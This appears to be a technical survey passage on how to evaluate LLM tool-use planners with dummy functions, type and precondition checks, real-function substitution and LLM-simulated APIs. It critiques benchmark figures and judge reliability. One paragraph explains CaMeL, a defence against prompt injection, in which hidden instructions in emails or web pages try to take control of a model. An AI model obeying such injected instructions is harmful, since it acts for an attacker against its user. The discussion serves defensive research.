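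Ten runs of 100 queries make 1,000 attempts, so each average should be a multiple of 0.1%, but none of the four is, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some attempts may have been left out of the count. For example, seven successes in 16 would give exactly 43.75%, though many other fractions would also fit. If the averages are based on fewer than 100 queries, the lead over DFSDT is even less certain.

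### What CodeSynth's perfect score measures

Kumar and colleagues tested CodeSynth separately on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval-X and MBPP, which include correct solutions. They parsed each pseudo-function and the matching solution into syntax trees, then calculated an F1 score for the overlap. The score rose with the number of repair rounds:

| Repair rounds | HumanEval-X | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
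| 1 | 0.844 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 1.00 covers only the function's header, not its body, which contains the return value. In one exercise, the function should count the vowels in a word. CodeSynth's version has the right name, argument and types, but returns 0 for every word. In another, the function should insert a number between the elements of a list. The description includes a worked example with the answer `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`, but the pseudo-function returns `[0]`. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether dummy values resemble real ones.

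A poor dummy value can mislead the planner by making a correct plan fail or an incorrect one succeed. If the pseudo-function for `find_orders` returned an empty list, Plan A would crash when it looked for the latest date, although it's correct for any customer who has an order. The planner would then revise a plan that had no error. For a tool that summarizes data, CodeSynth produced the value `{"dummy_key": "dummy_value"}`. A plan that reads a real field from this summary fails, while one that reads `dummy_key` succeeds.

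### What a clean run establishes

If a program runs to the end, its syntax is valid, the functions it called exist under those names, and the arguments it passed have the right names and number. Where the program itself used a returned value, for example by reading `order.id` or looping over a list, the value's type allowed that operation. The test is useful when nobody can call the real functions, and it is very easy to repeat.

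A successful run is weaker evidence of correct types than it seems. `cancel_order(order)` passes the whole order instead of its `id`, but the pseudo-function returns `True` regardless of the argument. One of the published PrivateEval plans seems to have the same problem. It passes the output of `stats_analysis`, a `KnowledgeFrame`, to `knowledge_summary`, whose description specifies a dictionary. The names of the columns to summarize are also made up, because TOPGUN had no data file to read, and the pseudo-function would accept any names.

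A run without errors doesn't show that the plan does what the user asked. Plan C passes because the dummy list holds only one order, which is both the first and the latest. A longer list alone wouldn't expose the mistake, because `cancel_order` accepts any order number. The evaluator would need to list several orders, oldest first, and record which one the plan cancelled. Pseudo-functions that do this begin to imitate the service's behavior, like simulators that compute a response to each call.

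LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *RubricRefine* that such silent mistakes are common. Among planners that write programs, they found that the main failures were using the wrong tool, passing on the wrong value and returning a result in the wrong form. Most programs with these mistakes finish without raising an error. In one example, a user wants a hotel with a gym and no pool. The program passes "-pool" to the booking function as a preference, and the function accepts it.

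Their alternative is a checklist that a language model writes for each task from the request and the tool descriptions. One check might be whether each value comes from an earlier call or from the request. The model grades the program against the checklist and revises it for up to five rounds before anything runs. On M3ToolEval, whose tasks combine several tools, the average success rate over seven models was 86%, compared with 62% for programs without revision and 74% for a method that ran the code with working tools and revised it after errors. Real error messages helped, but the checklist helped more because it could catch mistakes that produce no error message.

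When LeVine and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a program that only checked calls against signatures, the results were worse than with no revision. This is discouraging for pseudo-functions, because a planner that uses them learns mostly from signature errors, although an interpreter also catches errors between calls. In another test, they replaced the argument names in the documentation with wrong ones. GPT-4o then succeeded 60% of the time without revision but only 42% with the checklist, because it changed correct calls to match the documentation. CodeSynth works from the same kind of descriptions, so it would copy a wrong name into the pseudo-function, and TOPGUN would change its plan to match.

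### Checking types without running the plan

A type checker reads a program and works out what kind of value each variable holds, without needing dummy values. It would reject `cancel_order(order)` because the function expects a text string and an order isn't one. It also examines every line, including loops and branches that a run with dummy data might skip.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses two Python type checkers, mypy and pyright, to look for calls to library functions that a language model has invented. Python's type checkers need only each function's signature, which these two get from automatically generated "type stubs" that contain no working code. A stub is in effect a pseudo-function without the dummy value.

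Languages with stricter typing have this check built in. In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer leaves a gap in a Scala program, states the type of result that belongs there and describes the task in words. A language model writes code for the gap while the program is running, and the compiler checks that code against the expected type and the available functions before any of it runs. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) combines compiler errors with rougher checks on the whole plan, such as whether the necessary functions appear and whether the outputs of early calls can serve as inputs to later ones. The compiler's messages then guide repairs, much as the interpreter's do in TOPGUN.

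Type checking would have caught the error in DevRev's sample answer, which passed a list where text was expected. It doesn't help with Plan C, because the oldest order and the newest order have the same type.

### Checking preconditions and effects

A signature specifies how to call a function, but not when the call is allowed or what it changes. Researchers in classical planning, a branch of AI that long predates language models, describe each action by its preconditions and effects. A precondition must be true before the action, and an effect is true afterward. For `refund`, the precondition might be that the order is cancelled, and the effect might be that the customer has the money back.

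With such descriptions, software can construct plans as well as check them. Agarwal, Sreepathy and colleagues (2024), in *LLM+Reasoning+Planning for Supporting Incomplete User Queries in Presence of APIs*, built plans this way for nine business functions, such as producing a profit-and-loss report. A language model translates the request into logical facts. A solver adds whatever follows from them and rejects contradictions, such as an end date before the start date. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of calls that reaches the goal. If the user hasn't specified dates for the report, the plan includes a call that asks for them. If no sequence works, the planner returns no plan. The success rate was above 95% in most cases, but the researchers wrote the definitions of all nine functions by hand.

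Other systems leave the planning to a language model and use the conditions as a filter or a test. *ToolGate* (2026) removes every tool whose precondition doesn't hold at the current step. In *Soteria* (2026), a run is acceptable if each call meets its precondition and the whole sequence obeys a set of rules. One rule is that a reservation must be retrieved before it is cancelled. The online shop's function descriptions don't specify whether the refund may come before the cancellation, but a similar rule would.

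Stated effects could also expose Plan C. Suppose the shop specifies that `latest_order` returns the most recent order and that `find_orders` returns all orders in no particular sequence. The goal is to cancel and refund the most recent order. A checker can prove that Plan B reaches this goal, and also Plan A if it knows what `max` does. It rejects Plan C because it can't prove that `orders[0]` is the most recent order. A run with dummy values, by contrast, accepts any plan that runs without a problem, even if there is no reason to believe that the plan is right. To use a checker, someone must express the customer's goal formally and write accurate conditions for every function.

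Language models can draft the conditions, but their drafts contain errors. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written company policies into preconditions for tools, then compares each draft with the tools' signatures. This check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 drafts for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. Some of these drafts depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have, and would have blocked the tool permanently.

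A missing detail in the description is harder to repair. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer the preconditions and effects of 100 synthetic tools, then used these to decide which tools to offer a planner at each step. The correct next tool was among those offered in 84.1% of steps when Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the conditions from the documentation, and in 100% when the conditions were inferred from recorded runs. Part of the difference came from the description of a calendar search tool. Several models concluded from it that the search returns a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event, and only the recorded runs showed that the search supplied one. Recorded runs are not available in a black-box setting.

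## Substituting real functions into a finished plan

A type checker or a run with dummy values can show that a plan is well formed, but answering the user's request requires running the real functions. The planner doesn't have to run them itself. In substitution, the owner of the functions puts them into the finished plan and runs it.

Substituting real functions suits a company that won't give outsiders access to its systems, because it hands over only its function signatures and some requests. It can read each plan before running it and refuse any call it considers dangerous. The planner never experiments, so the real functions run only when a finished plan calls them. The evaluator gets real responses and a final answer, which dummy values can't provide. Kumar and colleagues point out that a general-purpose planner might work this way in practice, with the client running the plan using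 its own functions. Substitution is also the most realistic test of such a planner.

In the "gray box evaluation", the planner ran in the black-box setting and never received the real responses for another attempt.

### From a blind plan to a complete solution

Kumar and colleagues tested TOPGUN, their program-writing planner, on ToolBench. In one request, a student wants to know which C++ versions a compiler service offers, and the prayer times for zone KTN02 in Kelantan, Malaysia. The procedure has five steps:

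1. TOPGUN writes a program with pseudo-functions and repairs it until it runs.
2. A parser extracts the calls and puts them into the format of ToolEval, ToolBench's scoring program. It leaves the responses and the final answer blank.
3. The evaluator replaces the pseudo-functions with real ones, and the real responses fill the blanks.
4. The evaluator adds a final answer.
5. A language-model judge compares the completed solution with another planner's solution to the same request and picks a winner.

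| Part of the solution | Blind plan | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| `c_versions()` | blank | six compilers, from GCC 5.3.0 to GCC 11.1.0 |
| `solat_time(code='KTN02')` | blank | seven times, from Imsak at 05:44 to Isyak at 20:42 |
| Final answer | blank | a written list of the versions and times |

Neither function returns the written answer, so something must have composed it after the calls, but Kumar and colleagues don't specify what. This matters because the judge reads that answer, and whatever wrote it had access to real responses that the planner never received.

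The example is easy because neither call uses the other's output. In the online shop, the dummy version of `find_orders` returns an order numbered A17, so a list of calls recorded during the dummy run would include `cancel_order("A17")`. Sending that list to the real shop would try to cancel an order that may not exist or may belong to someone else. The evaluator has to run the whole program again so that the real `find_orders` supplies the order number.

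### Why ToolBench can't score the blind plan

ToolBench has two measures, pass rate and win rate. Guo, Cheng and colleagues explain in *StableToolBench* (2024) that the judge for the pass rate decides whether a task is solvable and whether the answer solves it. A blank answer solves no task, but ToolEval also counts a task as passed if the judge considers it unsolvable, whatever the answer. A blind plan would therefore earn most of its points on tasks that the judge thought impossible. That score would be nearly arbitrary, because in six runs on the same 200 tasks, the GPT-3.5 judge counted between 23 and 68 as unsolvable.

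For the win rate, a solution that passes beats one that fails, and the judge decides all other cases. A blind plan would therefore lose to almost any completed solution, even one with exactly the same calls.

### TOPGUN's win rates

Kumar and colleagues compared TOPGUN with ReAct and DFSDT planners that received real API responses during planning. ToolBench has six test sets, and each reported win rate is an average over seven runs.

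| Opponent | Range over the six sets | Reported average | Mean of the six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with ReAct | 78.8–90.1% | 86.54% | 86.54% |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 73.8–93.7% | 80.27% | 81.10% |
| GPT-4 with DFSDT | 71.1–82.1% | 78.59% | 75.24% |

The reported averages for the two GPT-4 opponents don't match the six results they should come from, even after weighting by set size. Five of the ToolBench sets have 200 tasks and the sixth has 100, which gives weighted averages of 80.0% and 74.9%. The discrepancy for DFSDT is more than three points, but TOPGUN still wins about three in four comparisons.

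Kumar and colleagues also report "improvements" for TOPGUN of 22.54% over GPT-4 with ReAct and 16.14% over GPT-4 with DFSDT. These are percentage-point differences between win rates against a common opponent, ChatGPT with ReAct. TOPGUN's win rate was 86.54%, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4 with ReAct and 70.4% for GPT-4 with DFSDT.

It is surprising that a blind planner beat planners that could read every response. But the comparison used win rate, which measures only which of two solutions the judge prefers, and a solution can win even when both fail. Kumar and colleagues gave no pass rate for TOPGUN, so their results don't show how many requests it solved.

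### How reliable the judge is

Guo and colleagues checked language-model judges against labels from three human annotators. On 50 comparisons between solutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ToolBench's standard judge, agreed with the human label 56% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed 78% of the time. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo runs from roughly 42% to 70%, so it may have done no better than chance, which would give about 50%.

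This accuracy is hard to reconcile with TOPGUN's results. Suppose that a judge is right with probability *a*, whichever solution is better, and that TOPGUN's solution is truly better in a share *w* of comparisons. The expected win rate is then

*aw* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

If *a* is 0.56, this can't exceed 56%, even if TOPGUN's solution is better every time. Yet TOPGUN's reported averages are around 80%, so Kumar and colleagues' ChatGPT judge must either have been much more accurate on their comparisons than GPT-3.5 was on Guo and colleagues' sample, or have made errors that favored TOPGUN. Such a bias is plausible because ReAct and DFSDT leave failed attempts in their solutions, while a plan written in advance contains no exploratory calls and may look tidier.

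Win rates also vary between runs. Guo and colleagues ran the same tree-search planner three times on 200 tasks against the same opponent, and its win rates were 54%, 48% and 56%. TOPGUN's lead is much larger than this spread, so random variation probably doesn't explain it. The judge may still be systematically biased, and averaging over seven runs wouldn't remove that bias.

### What goes wrong when the real functions go in

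A pseudo-function can differ from the real one in many ways. The online shop provides examples of six:

| Difference | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field names | An order has an `order_number` instead of an `id`. | The program stops before cancelling anything. |
| Empty results | The customer has no orders. | Plans A and C stop with an error. |
| Errors | `refund` returns `False` because the customer's card has expired. | The program continues, and the customer gets no refund. |
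| Paging | `find_orders` returns only the first 20 orders. | Plan A picks the latest of those 20. |
| Permissions | The account can cancel orders but can't refund them. | The shop cancels the order, but the refund fails. |
| Unstated ordering | `find_orders` puts the oldest order first. | Plan C cancels and refunds the oldest order. |

Wrong field names and empty results are the least serious problems, because the program stops before it changes anything. The permission problem is worse because it leaves the job half done. Paging makes even the reference plan wrong. For a customer with 50 orders, listed oldest first, Plan A would cancel the twentieth. Plan B, which calls `latest_order`, avoids the problem.

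ToolBench's record for its compiler service contains a dictionary with the keys "0" to "5", stored as text in a field called `response`. A planner might reasonably write code for a list of version names, but a Python program that looped over this text would get single characters, starting with a curly bracket.

Errors can also look like ordinary results. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool reports a failure, such as a departure date in the past, as text in its normal result and sets a separate field, `isError`, to true. A program that reads only the text would pass the error message to the next function as if it were data.

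Plan C is the hardest case because nothing fails and the final answer plausibly states that the most recent order has been cancelled and refunded, even though the plan cancelled a different one. A judge with the full list of orders could notice the mistake by comparing dates, but nothing in the results indicates an error. The evaluator needs to check the shop's database to see which order is now cancelled.

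### Default values that hide failures

TOPGUN's prompt for ToolBench makes some of these failures harder to detect. It requires the program to use realistic fallback values for missing fields and for list items it can't read. These fallbacks stay in the program after real functions are substituted, when a missing field usually indicates a real problem.

Suppose that a plan for the student's request contained this loop:

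```
for prayer in prayer_times:
    time = prayer.get('time', '05:45:00')
```

The real service stores each time in a field called `description`, not `time`, so the loop would give 05:45 for all seven entries without raising an error. Seven identical times might make the student suspicious, but a single invented phone number or price probably wouldn't.

Fallbacks can also distort the evaluation. A complete answer containing an invented value may pass where an honest report of failure wouldn't, and passing solutions are ranked above failing ones. The judge could compare the answer with the recorded responses, but GPT-3.5's accuracy gives little reason to rely on that check.

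The sample plans that Kumar and colleagues published don't always follow the prompt. A plan for looking up fitness trackers uses "N/A" for a missing price, which clearly shows that the price is missing. A plan for finding the most viewed drawing tutorial uses `'video_id_example'` for a missing video ID. A real video service would probably reject that ID, so the failure would at least be visible.

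As printed, however, the tutorial plan fails no matter what the search returns. Its loop uses `video` as a variable name, which overwrites the tool function of the same name, so the later call to `video` fails. If the search finds nothing, the program stops one line earlier, when it tries to read the number of a video that doesn't exist. The same happens if the service leaves out view counts, because the program then sets each count to 0 and selects a video only if its count is above 0. TOPGUN's repair loop should have caught these errors, so the printed program may differ from the one that ran.

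An evaluator can keep the fallbacks for debugging and disable them for the real run, so a missing field stops the program. Alternatively, the evaluator can log every fallback and treat any answer that depends on one as unsupported.

### ReWOO's plans with placeholders

Some working systems also write the plan before they have any results. An early example is ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", which Xu, Peng and colleagues introduced in *ReWOO* (2023). It has three parts. A planner writes all the steps in advance and uses placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. A worker then runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. Finally, a solver, which is also a language model, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. A plan to find someone's age might look like this:

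```
Look up the person.           #E1 = Wikipedia[the person's name]
Find the age in the article.  #E2 = LLM[What is the age, given #E1?]
```

The main purpose is to save tokens. A step-by-step planner such as ReAct sends its instructions, examples and history to the model again at every step. Let *C*, *S* and *Q* be the number of tokens in the instructions, the worked examples and the question, *k* the number of steps, and *L* the length of each step with its result. If all steps are equally long, Xu and colleagues' formulas for the number of input tokens simplify to:

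ReAct: *k*(*C* + *S* + *Q*) + *k*(*k* − 1)*L*/2

ReWOO: 2*C* + *S* + 2*Q* + *kL*

For example, if the instructions take 200 tokens, the examples 1,000, the question 50 and each step 300, a five-step task needs 9,250 input tokens with ReAct and 3,000 with ReWOO. With ten steps, the totals are 26,000 and 4,500. The gap widens because ReAct's total grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers now often charge less for repeated text, so the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in tokens.

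Xu and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-3.5, with the same tools for both:

| Benchmark | ReAct accuracy | ReWOO accuracy | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 40.8% | 42.4% | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 59.4% | 66.6% | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.0% | 62.4% | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 64.6% | 66.6% | 1,686 | 1,287 |
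| PhysicsQuestions (school physics) | 64.1% | 66.0% | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding (sports facts) | 58.6% | 61.3% | 1,720 | 854 |
| SOTUQA (a 2023 presidential address) | 64.8% | 70.2% | 1,840 | 1,049 |

Across the first six benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues also report an "absolute" accuracy gain of 4.4%, but the average difference in their table is 2.6 percentage points. Their figure is closer to the relative gain, which is about 4.5%. Most of the gains on individual benchmarks are small given the number of questions, though TriviaQA is the clearest exception. So the evidence that ReWOO saves tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. A later comparison by Otani and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although their advance planner could replan after a failure.

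These tasks also provide little evidence about plans that change things, such as canceling an order, which a planner can't do from memory. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% with no tools, well above either method, because it could answer many of the questions from memory.

Xu and colleagues also examined 100 failures of each method. Bad reasoning contributed to 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct reached its text limit in 18 cases, often after alternating between two tools that both failed, and ReWOO never did. But the search didn't find relevant information in 29 of ReWOO's failures, compared with 20 of ReAct's. Some of ReWOO's plans assumed that a Wikipedia result would include a person's age when it didn't, which is the same problem as a missing field after substitution.

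In another test, every tool returned "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. Since the tools returned no evidence, the solver presumably supplied ReWOO's remaining correct answers from its own knowledge. Xu and colleagues describe this as robustness, which it is for a quiz, but in a shop, an answer that looks the same whether or not the tools worked would be a defect.

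Planning in advance works poorly in an unfamiliar environment. Xu and colleagues give the example of putting a vase in a safe, in a room with many drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that can't look around has to plan a search of every place the vase might be, while a step-by-step planner can stop once it finds the vase. ReWOO is still used for more predictable work, and NVIDIA's *ReWOO Agent* documents a version in the company's software for building agents.

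### Programs that handle results for the model

A newer approach is to have the model write a program that calls the tools and passes data between them, as TOPGUN's plans do. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a sales database. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript when it arrives and then writes it out again in the next call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. A program can pass the transcript along without the model reading it, which also helps privacy.

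In Anthropic's example, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000 (98.7%). Most of the reduction comes from a different change, in which the model loads only the tool definitions it needs instead of loading all of them at the start. The figures illustrate a favorable case and aren't an average over a set of tasks.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports measurements for the programs themselves. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark the company calls GIA. The accuracy gains are modest, but they suggest that a model can do well without reading every intermediate result.

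In one of Anthropic's examples, the task is to find which employees exceeded their travel budget. The program fetches a team of 20 people, requests each person's expenses, adds them up and compares the total with a limit. The model receives only the names and amounts of the few people over budget, instead of more than 2,000 expense items. But the program reads fields called `amount` and `travel_limit`, which don't appear in the example's one-line descriptions. If the real service used a different name for either field, the program would fail when it ran.

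Claude has more information than TOPGUN in this situation because it receives the program's output, and it can write another program if something is wrong. It can also start with a short program that prints a few records, then write the rest once it knows the field names. Anthropic considers programs less useful than ordinary calls when the model needs to reason about every intermediate result. Developers must also provide a secure place to run the code, with limits on what it can do.

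CaMeL, a design published in 2025, writes the program in advance to guard against prompt injection, an attack in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions meant to take control of the model that reads it. The planning model writes its program from the user's request alone, so it never reads untrusted text. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts details such as an address from that text. The program's interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against security rules before a tool call. Hidden instructions can't add a step to the plan, though they may still corrupt a value the plan uses.

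### Declared output schemas

All these designs work better when the planner knows in advance what a tool will return. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a tool to declare this in an output schema. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists structured output among the additions of June 2025. The schema for the shop's `find_orders` might be:

```
{
  "type": "array",
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
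    "properties": {
      "id":   {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["id", "date"]
  }
}
```

The planner can now write `id` without guessing, and a program that generates pseudo-functions can give its dummy orders the right fields. The schema is also useful after substitution. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that declares one must return structured results that match it, and the application receiving them should check that they do. This check would catch an order without an `id` before the plan could replace the missing number with an invented one.

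In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) began allowing any JSON value as structured output, including a plain list like this one. The Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output* explains how the official Python toolkit can generate the schema from a function's declared return type. This makes developers less likely to change the code and forget to update the schema.

Schemas are optional, though, and servers don't always follow them. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user reports that a tool for listing open windows declares an output schema but returns no structured content. A program written from that schema would have no structured content to read.

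A response can also match its schema and still make the plan go wrong. The schema for `find_orders` allows an empty list or the first page of a longer one, and the schema for `refund` allows `False`. The `find_orders` schema also doesn't specify how the orders are sorted, so the developer has to put that in the description, which is easy to forget. Anthropic advises developers to document return formats clearly, but its example description of `get_orders` lists each order's number, total, status, items and creation time without specifying whether the newest or the oldest order comes first. A planner could therefore get every field name right and still write Plan C.

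## Simulating API responses with a language model

When a language model simulates the service, the planner can read each response before it makes the next call. It can then correct a wrong guess about what a tool will return, which it couldn't do if it wrote its whole plan in advance. The evaluator needs no real service and little more than the tools' descriptions.

A simulator can also base its response on earlier calls and their results. A pseudo-function for `refund` returns `True` for any order number, but a simulator can return an error if the number isn't in the list of orders it returned earlier.

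### Staging rare and dangerous situations

Evaluators can tell a simulator what should go wrong. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including tool calls, web search and a computer terminal, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. One of their prompts describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. The simulator has to show a software package downloading normally and then failing to unpack, and a later disk report has to show that the disk is full. Another instruction makes a tool return partial results, so the planner has to ask for the rest. In the online shop, an evaluator could use this to test whether a planner notices that `find_orders` has returned only the first 20 orders.

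The Qwen Team also recommends simulation for irreversible operations and for proprietary systems that outsiders can't run. Safety researchers adopted the idea early. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu to identify the risks of tool-using agents by having a language model emulate the tools in a sandbox (a closed test environment). A planner can send money to the wrong account in an emulated bank without anyone losing money.

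### StableToolBench's server

Guo and colleagues turned to simulation for a more ordinary reason, which was that many of ToolBench's web APIs had stopped working. Their benchmark, StableToolBench, puts a server between the planner and the APIs. The server handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It searches a cache of earlier calls for the same API and arguments, and returns the stored response if it finds one.
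2. If the cache has no match, it tries the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response. It receives the API's documentation and up to five real calls to that API from the cache, with their responses.

The server then adds the new response to the cache, even if GPT-4 Turbo generated it, so the next planner to make the same call gets the same response. Because the second step can call a real API, the server isn't safe for tools that delete or buy things. An evaluator who wants no real calls would have to remove that step.

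Guo and colleagues measured how often the cache had an answer, using eight combinations of model and planning method:

| Version of the cache | Stored responses | Calls answered from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 28,388 | 11.4–11.8% |
| Intermediate | 151,152 | 34.5–36.2% |
| Final | 164,980 | 75.8–97.0% |

The final version of the cache contained about 97% of the calls made by the four combinations that used older models, and between 75.8% and 91.4% for each of the four that used newer models. Adding the last 8% of the entries more than doubled these rates. Those entries probably came from earlier runs of similar planners on the same questions. The cache might match far fewer calls from a new planner that phrases its arguments differently, and Guo and colleagues say they are unsure how well it will work for future methods.

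The server does make scores stable. GPT-4 with tree search solved 69.7% of tasks when all of a set of tools worked, and 71.4%, 71.2% and 69.9% when Guo and colleagues switched off 10%, 20% and 50% of them. This stability is useful for comparing planners tested months apart. But a simulator that was consistently wrong would also give stable scores, so the stability isn't evidence that the simulated responses were right.

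### Responses that look real to people

Guo and colleagues tested realism on 70 working APIs. They showed three annotators a real and a simulated response to the same call and asked which looked more like a real API's response. The annotators often declared a tie, and otherwise tended to pick the simulated one. In a separate check, one person compared 50 simulated responses with the documentation, found 90% reasonable and 6% unreasonable, and was unsure about the rest.

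Both checks measure plausibility. The annotators didn't know the correct answer, and Guo and colleagues didn't think a simulator needed to supply it. They argue that if a user asks about today's weather, any reasonable temperature will do. That is fair if the evaluator only wants to know whether the planner can find and call a weather tool, but not if the planner's next step should depend on the temperature.

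The simulator's prompt also favors successful responses. It instructs GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty, to write a response with practical content, and to use its own judgment if the real examples are mostly error messages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, object that StableToolBench therefore answers invalid calls that a real server would reject. In this respect it is less strict than a pseudo-function, where Python raises an error for the misnamed argument in `cancel_order(id=order.id)`. This simulator might well confirm the cancellation.

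Later prompts are meant to fix this. The one in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), written for a free model with 8 billion parameters, instructs the simulator to check the call first and return an error if it is malformed, names an unknown tool or lacks a required argument.

### MirrorAPI and the difference between plausible and faithful

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prompted simulator with a trained one. Guo and colleagues collected calls to web APIs on the RapidAPI marketplace, along with the responses. They discarded most of the failed calls but kept about 10,000 that had failed because of bad arguments, so the simulator would learn when to return an error. GPT-4o wrote some additional request-response pairs, modeled on the real ones. The final dataset had about 95,000 pairs from more than 7,400 APIs. For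 nearly half the pairs, o1-preview wrote an explanation of how the API might have produced the response. Guo and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, MirrorAPI, on the pairs and explanations.

They compared its responses with real ones using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings. On both scales, 100 is a perfect match.

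| Test calls | BLEU, GPT-4o | BLEU, MirrorAPI | Cosine, GPT-4o | Cosine, MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar APIs, many training examples | 10.0 | 74.2 | 55.8 | 88.7 |
| Familiar APIs, a medium number | 12.4 | 80.0 | 53.4 | 89.8 |
| Familiar APIs, few | 14.8 | 86.3 | 52.8 | 94.2 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 89.9 | 36.0 | 94.1 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 35.6 | 63.1 | 69.9 |

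MirrorAPI is far ahead on APIs it was trained on. The last row matters more to an evaluator with a private or unbuilt service, because no simulator could have trained on that service's responses. MirrorAPI still does better there, but its responses differ considerably from the real ones. Guo and colleagues found the same weakness on calls from StableToolBench's cache, where MirrorAPI scored only 27.1 on BLEU. Its score rose to 84.9 after further training on about 110,000 cached calls.

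The results for o1-preview show that a response can follow the documentation well and still be wrong. On successful calls to new APIs, a GPT-4o judge gave o1-preview 7.67 out of 10 for following the documentation and the request, and MirrorAPI 6.86. But o1-preview's responses were less similar to the real ones, with a BLEU score of 19.2 compared with MirrorAPI's 35.6. Documentation leaves out much of what a service does, so a model can fill the gaps sensibly without matching the service's actual behavior.

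This difference changes planners' scores. Guo and colleagues wrote 158 new queries for APIs that still worked, then ran three models with two planning methods each in three environments: the real APIs, MirrorAPI and a simulation by GPT-4o. Success rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, but rates with GPT-4o were much lower. The lower rates are a little surprising, since a lenient simulator might be expected to inflate planners' scores. The queries probably used mostly APIs from MirrorAPI's training data, so the close match may not hold for new APIs.

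A simulator can also stay close to reality by inventing as little as possible. The one in *Firefly* (2026) starts from recorded calls to real APIs. If a new call means the same as a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded response unchanged. If the call differs in a minor detail, such as the file format, a language model adapts the recorded response. If nothing similar was recorded, the simulator returns an error. As a result, 78.9% of the responses that reached the planner were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. But a planner with a valid but unusual approach may get an error that the real service would never return.

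### How a simulator can pass Plan C

Plan C takes the first order in the list, but the description of `find_orders` doesn't specify how the list is sorted, so a simulator has to choose a sequence. If it happens to list the newest order first, Plan C cancels the right order and passes.

None of the realism tests would catch this. Both sequences fit the documentation and look real to a person, and a similarity score would barely distinguish them because the two lists contain the same orders.

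The simulator may also be more likely to return items in the order the plan assumes. Both the simulator and the planner are language models, probably trained on a good deal of API documentation in which the newest item comes first, as in Stripe's list of charges. If the same model fills both roles, the test partly measures whether its simulated responses match the assumptions in its own plans.

One real response from `find_orders`, with dates, would show the sequence in which the shop returns orders, and StableToolBench's simulator would receive that response as an example. When no real responses exist, the evaluator could run each plan several times and instruct the simulator to vary whatever the description leaves open. Plan C would then fail whenever the oldest order came first, while Plans A and B would pass every time. These runs would show that Plan C depends on a guess about the sequence,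 but not which sequence the real shop uses.

### EnvSimBench and changes in stored data

API calls that change data are harder to simulate than calls that look something up, because the simulator has to remember each change and reflect it in later responses. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes simulation by language models as scalable but unreliable, partly because the models track changes inconsistently. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for agents, says that the fidelity of these environments to the real world is under-researched.

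*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly, using 400 individual tool calls from 167 programmed environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. Seven leading models received each call, the tool's source code and all the data stored before the call. They had to predict the message the tool would return and every change to the stored data. Liu and colleagues ran the real code to get the correct results, so they didn't need a language-model judge.

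The table gives the share of samples in which a model predicted the stored data exactly. The models answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | No changes | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% |
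| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% |

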